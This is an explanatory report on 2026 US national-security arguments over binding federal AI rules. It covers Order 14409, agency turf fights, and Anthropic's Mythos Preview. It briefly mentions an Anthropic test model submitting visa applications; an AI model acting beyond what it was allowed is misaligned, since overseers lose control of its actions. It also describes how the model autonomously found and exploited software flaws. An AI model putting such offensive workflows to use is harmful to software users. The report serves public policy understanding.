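# National-security arguments for and against binding federal AI rules in the United States

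## The agencies, the companies and the kinds of rule

Both sides of the debate over binding federal AI rules in the United States appeal to national security. They disagree about whether the government should have legal power to test, restrict or stop the most capable AI models. Some intelligence, defence and cyber officials want that power because they see these models as possible instruments of espionage and attack. Much of the AI industry and other officials reply that legal duties would slow American developers in a race with China. Congress has passed no law on how companies build or test the most powerful systems, and no agency has clear authority to step in. Representative Lori Trahan described that gap in June 2026, in remarks included in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

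### Frontier models and software flaws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it loses that status when better models arrive. Few companies build them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Nvidia sells many of the chips on which such models run. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that leaders from all six companies signed the White House accord, a one-page voluntary pact on AI safety, in September 2026.

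Security agencies worry most about what AI models can do with software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. To find one, a person or a model has to read a great deal of code, work out how distant parts of it interact and build an input that triggers the fault. A defender then writes a patch to fix the fault, while an attacker writes an exploit that uses it to break in. Most of the work is the same for both, so a model that gets better at repair also gets better at attack. Developers can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but this doesn't remove the skill.

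AI models have already been used for both defense and attack. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed about 270 bugs in Firefox with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other models. Google's threat analysts identified an attacker exploiting an unpublished vulnerability with a technique that AI had developed, the first such case they had found. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cited that case in a June 2026 analysis, adding that models had found decades-old flaws in browsers and operating systems and had built working exploits for some flaws far faster than people could.

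Speed matters because a patch protects users only after they install it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Much of the policy argument is therefore about who gets a new model first. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could look for flaws before others did.

Besides software, companies and officials also worry about whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Uren points out that the National Security Agency doesn't have that kind of expertise, and that no single agency has all the knowledge a full review needs.

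### The kinds of rule

A binding rule is a legal duty on a developer, backed by a penalty or an order. A voluntary arrangement is one a developer may decline or leave without legal penalty. Nearly every measure in the debate has both a binding and a voluntary version. The table lists the measures roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Kind of rule | Voluntary version | Binding version |
|---|---|---|
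| Incident reporting | A developer tells officials about a serious failure or misuse when it sees fit | A law defines an incident, sets a deadline and punishes silence |
| Disclosure of safety plans | A company publishes its own safety policy and may rewrite it at will | A law requires publication and penalises false statements |
| Testing before release | A developer lends a model to government testers by agreement | A developer must hand the model over before it may release it |
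| Security standards | A company follows published advice on protecting its models from theft | A law prescribes the safeguards, and inspectors check them |
| Licensing | A developer seeks a seal of approval but may release without one | Release without official permission is unlawful |
| Emergency shutdown | A company withdraws a model when officials ask | An official orders the withdrawal and can enforce it |

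Testing, which produces information, is easy to confuse with licensing, which gives an official a veto. The law firm Jones Walker argued that "the ability to say no" separates oversight from observation. A government can require tests without having a veto, if the developer must submit the model but may release it whatever the result. It can also set binding standards without licensing anything, as the United States does for cars. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press described how federal officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national safety standards. American car makers then certify their own vehicles against those standards, and no official approves each model before sale. A new drug, by contrast, may not be sold until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and people who speak of "an FDA for AI" mean this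 stricter arrangement.

Emergency shutdown works on a model that a company runs on its own computers and offers as a service, but it works badly on an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then run and alter it. A later order to the developer leaves every existing copy in place, so only a rule that applies before release can do much.

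A company may also feel pressure to agree to a legally voluntary test, because it fears a worse measure or wants a government contract. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August 2026 that the federal system had become "voluntary" in name only. Dean Ball had made a similar argument in June, from a different political direction, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

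### The federal bodies

Seven bodies recur in the dispute.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency. Under Order 14409, the executive order of June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary pre-release review, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. Its head, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that President Trump announced in October 2026.
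- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The National Cyber Director advises the President on cyber policy from inside the White House. In May 2026 the director proposed a centre for evaluating new models within ODNI, Uren reported.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has gone by CAISSI since autumn 2026, tests models for the Commerce Department.
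- The Treasury looks after the security of the financial sector. Order 14409 put it in charge of forming a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
- The Pentagon's research and engineering office directs military technology. Its head, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and sits on the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

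None of the seven agencies can write a general rule for AI developers. CISA issues Binding Operational Directives, but the ones that Order 14409 calls for cover the government's own civilian systems. The Treasury writes rules on banking and sanctions but has no comparable power over AI models. ODNI and the National Cyber Director mainly coordinate. The NSA can measure a model's capabilities and classify the results. Another part of the Commerce Department, the one that administers export controls, has the most direct legal authority over developers.

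Some of these bodies are also customers. The Pentagon buys AI on a large scale, and in February 2026 it clashed with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its Claude models. A presidential memorandum of June 6 then directed the whole national security establishment to adopt AI faster (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), but it also called for rigorous testing. An agency that buys AI under these instructions has reasons both to want a model early and to want it held back, which helps explain why officials in the same department can disagree about regulation.

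CAISSI is the only one of the seven whose main job is testing AI. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and it started work in 2024. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, judges that it kept its core mission. Since autumn 2026 its full name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

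Its powers have stayed modest under all three names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and help with voluntary standards, but no power to make rules. It also lists a task unusual for a testing body, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, the Associated Press reported.

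The latest name change is part of a wider one. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the order, SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, Stanciuc explained, and older rules and contracts keep their wording. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" differently, for a machine far more capable than any human.

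### Executive orders and statutes

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. Orders generally govern officials and agencies and affect private people only indirectly, according to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). The President has no power over private citizens unless the Constitution or a statute grants it. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*.

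A general licensing duty would forbid private companies to release AI models without a licence. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, so the President needs a statute that authorises such a ban, and no existing statute plainly does so for AI models. Courts have also grown wary of agencies that find sweeping new powers in old laws, and they expect Congress to speak clearly on questions of major economic importance.

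A President can still use narrower powers that Congress has already granted. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial preparedness, to require some developers to report on their models and tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that this stretched the statute beyond its text and history. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. Each law has its own purpose and limits, and neither creates a general permit system.

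The official text of Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the section on model review as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law.

A statute could put the duty on the developer directly and attach a penalty. It could also name a responsible agency, let that agency write detailed rules, and set out how a company may appeal. Congress can also displace state AI laws, which the President generally cannot do alone, as the legal institute LawAI explains. Statutes are also harder to undo than executive orders. Trump's administration began dismantling Biden's AI measures less than fifteen months after Biden signed his order, and did not need a vote in Congress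 to do it. A statute would still have to survive First Amendment challenges, since lawyers disagree about how far models and their outputs count as protected speech.

### Dates, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- January 23, 2025: President Trump signs Order 14179, telling officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI.
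- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, an event that Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, discussed.
- February 2026: The Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk".
- March 2026: Trump releases a National Cyber Strategy, one of the steps listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
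- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos.
- May 8, 2026: CAISI takes down its notice of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- May 21, 2026: Trump calls off the signing of a draft order on model review, the subject of Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Order 14409.
- June 6, 2026: Trump issues the memorandum on AI in national security.
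- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department requires a licence to give foreign persons access to two Anthropic models.
- Late June 2026: OpenAI appears to limit GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request, the Foundation for American Innovation notes.
- August 2026: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
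- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- November 24, 2026: CAISSI publishes draft guidance on measuring how far AI adds to a person's abilities, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and takes comments through December and until February 22, 2027.

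## Who supports and who opposes binding rules

For several weeks in May 2026, Trump administration officials fought over how to respond to Mythos. They disagreed about whether the government should examine frontier models before release, whether companies should be legally required to submit them, and which agency should run the process. Reporters mostly sorted the officials into supporters and opponents of regulation, but an official could want the NSA to see every powerful model early and still oppose a law requiring companies to submit their models.

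Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from unnamed officials and lobbyists, who had reasons to make their own side look good. On-the-record statements are fewer and usually milder.

### The fight over who should test models

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, began consulting OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about a possible executive order. The office's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements first, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which retells a Politico report based on unnamed officials.

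Cairncross's office also proposed the evaluation centre inside ODNI, and national-security aides wanted intelligence agencies to judge new models. One unnamed official told Politico that this would let the agencies study and exploit the models before Russia and China learned of the new capabilities (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, 2026). So the agencies wanted the models for their own operations as well as for defense. At a Washington conference that week, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, appeared to endorse letting the intelligence agencies see models early.

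Another argument concerned expertise. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's testers don't necessarily have access to classified information or to the advanced cyber methods that parts of the security establishment use.

The Commerce Department defended its centre, CAISI, which announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said CAISI staff were ordered within days to take the notice down and were given no explanation. Uren noted that the Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

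Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if a spy agency ran the tests, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported these arguments without naming the officials. One person told Politico that industry officials had themselves asked for the intelligence community to lead the reviews. This casts some doubt on the prediction about companies, but it comes from a single unnamed source and doesn't address how foreign governments would react.

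The phrase "knife fight", used for the contest between Commerce and the national-security aides, also comes from one unnamed person. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku quoted it in the Washington Post story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. They attributed their account of a sharp split over the intelligence agencies' role to two people familiar with the matter.

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to the most capable hacking tools, and he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, told Axios that he wanted proper testing "whether that's on the classified side or unclassified side". He thought the president could set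 up a process by executive action while Congress worked on a law.

Among the president's senior aides, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, came closest to publicly proposing a binding rule. He said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", as Kahn reported. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI.

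### The signing that Trump called off

The draft order that came out of these talks placed no duty on companies by the time it reached the president. Developers could have chosen to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The draft gave a central role to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and its roles for the NSA and the Treasury were much the same as those later set out in Order 14409.

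The White House invited leaders from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

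David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, played the best-documented role in the reversal. He had reviewed the order that week, and White House officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to object that a voluntary review might later become mandatory. The next morning he called the president without telling anyone, including his own staff. This account comes from *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), a Politico article based on interviews with a senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed. Sacks did not comment.

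Accounts differ on how much the other calls mattered. The Washington Post reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had convinced Trump not to sign. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reported that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but a source in the article said the main reason he didn't sign was his own dislike of regulation.

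Musk called the Post's report false, writing that he still didn't know what was in the order and that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to Pigman's AFP report *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). A call late on Thursday morning could fit both Axios's timing and the two denials, but it can't have caused the decision if it came after Trump had made it.

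People familiar with the matter gave Semafor another explanation for the delay, that industry figures had won over officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send deputies instead of their chief executives. These explanations could all be true, but only Trump's stated reason is on the record, and it matches the argument that Sacks reportedly made to him.

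Kahn reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, had said publicly the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". But three people told Politico that industry officials had pushed to cut the review's 90-day period to 14 days.

On his podcast that month, Sacks accepted that Mythos raised legitimate concerns and that the country needed defenses. But he said that government approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That argument holds only as long as every company with a comparable model also chooses to withhold it.

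### How the order came back

Wiles then led a group that wanted to revive the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross joined her, and Sacks opposed them. Unnamed aides described this split in *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed Order 14409.

A source told Axios that Sacks had won a shorter review window of 30 days and a limit to advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The source said he had also kept the framework voluntary while others, whom the source did not name, pushed to make it mandatory. The article also says Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for the sentence that rules out licensing. But the leaked May draft already had that sentence, which Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, so the clearest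 change between the two versions was the length of the review.

Sacks praised the order on the day it was signed, stressing that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He had opposed a federal review of models that could become a condition of release, but not all federal review.

The table treats the three questions separately for each main participant. The last column gives the kind of evidence, because several of their positions are uncertain.

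| Actor | Should the government review models? | Should review bind companies? | Who should lead? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Reluctantly, for the most advanced models | No | No new regulator | Public statements; unnamed sources on the negotiations |
| Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles | Yes | No, they favoured a voluntary system | Bessent has sought a large part for the Treasury, rivals complain | Mostly unnamed officials |
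| Sean Cairncross | Yes | No, to judge by the draft his office worked on | A centre inside ODNI | Unnamed officials |
| Commerce Department | Yes | Voluntary testing, but it later imposed export controls | CAISI | Unnamed officials; published agreements and a signed letter |
| Emil Michael | Yes to early access for intelligence agencies | Reports conflict | Intelligence agencies, apparently | One speech; unnamed sources |
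| OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Both favoured the voluntary draft | No company position reported | OpenAI's lobbyist by name; press reports |
| Elon Musk and Meta | Reported to have opposed the draft | No | No position reported | Unnamed sources; both deny swaying the decision |
| Steve Bannon and allies | Yes | Yes, with approval before release | No position reported | Open letter |
| Jim Himes | Yes | No position reported | The NSA, with a role for Commerce | Public statement |

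### Splits inside both camps

Bessent and Cairncross both wanted the order but disagreed over who should handle the response. Sources told Axios for *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A named White House spokesperson responded that the two men were working closely together.

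Bessent's interest came partly from worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Wiles was receptive when he raised this with her. But CISA and NIST normally lead work on software flaws, and a technology-industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in them.

Commerce has not been consistently lenient either. It ran the voluntary testing programme and resisted a move to the spy agencies, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 2026 export directive, which Axios described as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

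Emil Michael's position is the hardest to determine. In late May, an unnamed White House official said he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were among those who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them. By October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), grouped him with Sacks as wary that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among frontier companies. Bessent and Wiles were still working privately to encourage some oversight.

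Michael may have changed his mind, or the sources may have been describing different policies. An official could favour keeping one dangerous model away from China, which requires no general regulator, and still resist creating one. His public remarks in May don't show which explanation is right.

Companies were also divided, and not always as their leaders' reputations would suggest. Musk's xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI a little over two weeks before the cancelled ceremony. OpenAI supported the federal order and was also promoting state regulation, which can bind companies, as the federal draft could not. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved its state strategy.

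The strongest demand for a binding rule within Trump's coalition came from outside the government. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to the president, and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter asking for powerful models to be tested and approved before release. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters found that 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security, Kahn reported. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, and as far as the published figures show, its poll didn't ask voters to weigh a particular bill against its costs. Even so, the results suggest that opposition to regulation is not the settled view of the president's party.

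### The Pentagon as a buyer

The June 2026 national security memorandum contains the clearest statement of the Pentagon's interest as a customer. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC dates the memorandum to June 5, a day earlier than Klare does.

The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the public and national-security staff can use.

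Relying on several vendors also reduces the power of any one of them. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These terms came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year, but must report each exception to two senior White House advisers.

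The memorandum does require testing. Agencies must make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to help produce standard test methods. But these tests apply only to systems for government use, so a company whose model fails may lose a sale but can still release the model to everyone else. The memorandum also directs agencies to help "willing" companies protect their models from theft, so developers can decline.

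A defense official can support rigorous testing and oppose regulation without contradiction. The Pentagon benefits from seeing a model early and checking it before use, but a rule could hurt it by slowing development at every company, or by imposing compliance costs that drive out smaller vendors and leave it dependent on one or two. However, a review before public release need not delay the military, since the government could use the model while the public waits.

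Klare saw the memorandum's testing duties and contract powers as part of a more cautious turn, while EPIC objected that the administration was removing guardrails and paying only "lip service" to civil liberties. Both readings are partly right, because the memorandum tightens the government's control over its suppliers but also presses agencies to move faster.

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Brigadier General Reid Novotny is the chief AI officer at Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he called his command's approach "no politics" and said it was building systems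 that could switch between models, even if operators wanted an open-source one made in China.

Novotny was talking about choice of tools and did not ask for rules on developers. Klare reported that Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, warned in a *Foreign Affairs* article that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos" than many American policymakers hope. His warning supports urgent preparation, but either side could use it to argue about binding rules. Reporters relied on unnamed sources when they attributed blunter demands to security officials, such as mandatory testing or tighter limits on Mythos-type models.

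### The Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration had finished a review framework but had not published it or agreed on a regulator. The Super Intelligence Force, which followed in October, brings members of the rival camps together. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune.

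The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days from that date, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Kupor told Curi that his first job is to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries.

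The leaders issued a joint warning to AI companies in the same week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. They wrote that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They used the language of a regulator but imposed no new legal duty. At its first meeting, the group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

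Kupor, who is wary of legislation, told Curi that the worst course would be to build a regulatory scheme on the assumption of "a static set of knowledge," because the technology would soon overtake the rules. He suggested that different agencies might regulate different parts of AI. He and other officials think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional oversight.

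The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in November to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026) in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Despite the name, it is separate from Clayton's group.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Officials had already debated a version modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks opposed any new regulatory body, telling reporters there was already "a thicket of laws", according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Whether such a body would bind anyone depends on its membership rules. FINRA can fine and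 expel brokers because federal law requires most of them to join, but no law requires AI developers to join a similar body.

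## The argument that the government needs early warning

Officials who want to see new models before release usually give only part of their reasoning at a time. In full, it has five steps:

1. Dangerous capabilities now appear first inside private companies, sometimes without anyone there having aimed for them.
2. Defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get an equally good tool.
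3. Judging how dangerous a model is takes secret knowledge of which American systems are weak and what foreign adversaries can already do.
4. The government has that knowledge and the companies do not.
5. The government must therefore see the most capable models before their release.

Supporters of a binding rule also argue that the law should compel companies to hand these models over, a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Most of the public evidence for the five steps comes from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026.

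### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to attack software, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Only a month earlier, the same team wrote that the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

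One of their tests used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

Another test covered about 7,000 points of entry into roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

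To look for unknown flaws, the team put a program and its source code on a system isolated from the internet and gave the model a short prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, reading the code, running the program and testing their guesses. A final copy checked each report and threw out trivial ones. The model found nearly all the flaws without human help after the first prompt.

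The oldest flaw was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also took less than a day and less than $2,000 to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. Intelligence services could always hire experts to do such work, but at these prices a small criminal group could afford it too.

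Anthropic was testing its own product, and it withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because they were still unpatched. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove it had held them. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), which Anthropic published in May, reported a larger check of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

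Outside testers also found a large advance. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as it had fixed in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

The advance was part of a longer trend. In 2024 Google's Project Zero reported the first unknown vulnerability found by an AI model, and in early 2026 Opus 4.6 found more than 500, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift the June 2026 export directive, so they had a reason to play down the difference. If they were right, dangerous capability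 was already spreading among developers, and the government would learn too little by monitoring only one company.

### The head start for defenders

Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it first to organisations that could fix important software. The launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase, chip makers such as Nvidia, and security firms such as CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

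On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, defenders had at most a year to prepare.

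By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and the company thought its count missed some patches. But some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

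Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that even a finished patch creates a new danger when it is published, because it shows attackers where the flaw was while many users have yet to install it.

The premise that defenders need time holds up well, but early warning helps only if it reaches the people who write and install patches. Showing a model to the NSA doesn't help an overworked software maintainer unless the agency passes on what it learns. With Mythos Preview, a private company gave defenders a head start before any federal review system existed.

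A review of only the most capable models would also miss some attacks. In written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness said Google's analysts had caught criminals using AI to find and exploit an unknown software flaw. They planned to use the flaw on a mass scale, but Google and the software's maker fixed it first. The witness added that attackers did not need unprecedented models, because they were building elaborate software around existing ones.

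### How officials reacted

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. The group included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to protect themselves against Mythos and similar models.

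That Friday, Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason in its announcement, saying it first needed better safeguards against misuse. Neither Hassett nor Anthropic mentioned a legal order.

Only some of the security agencies got the model. The NSA was using it by mid-April, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, two sources told Axios (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). CISA, which helps banks and power companies defend themselves, did not have it two weeks after the launch, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Government Executive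 (2026) reported. The White House also temporarily blocked Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cited.

A test on the government's own systems produced alarming evidence. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a claim he attributed to Rudd. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appeared in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

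The NSA declined to comment, so the public can't tell how many systems had flaws or how serious the flaws were. Even the official's account supports the claim that the government needs to test models against secret systems, because no company could have run that test alone.

The idea had support in Congress by June. At a House hearing two days after Trump signed Order 14409, a member of the cybersecurity subcommittee said the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do, in remarks published by Tech Policy Press. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

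### The reporting duty of 2023

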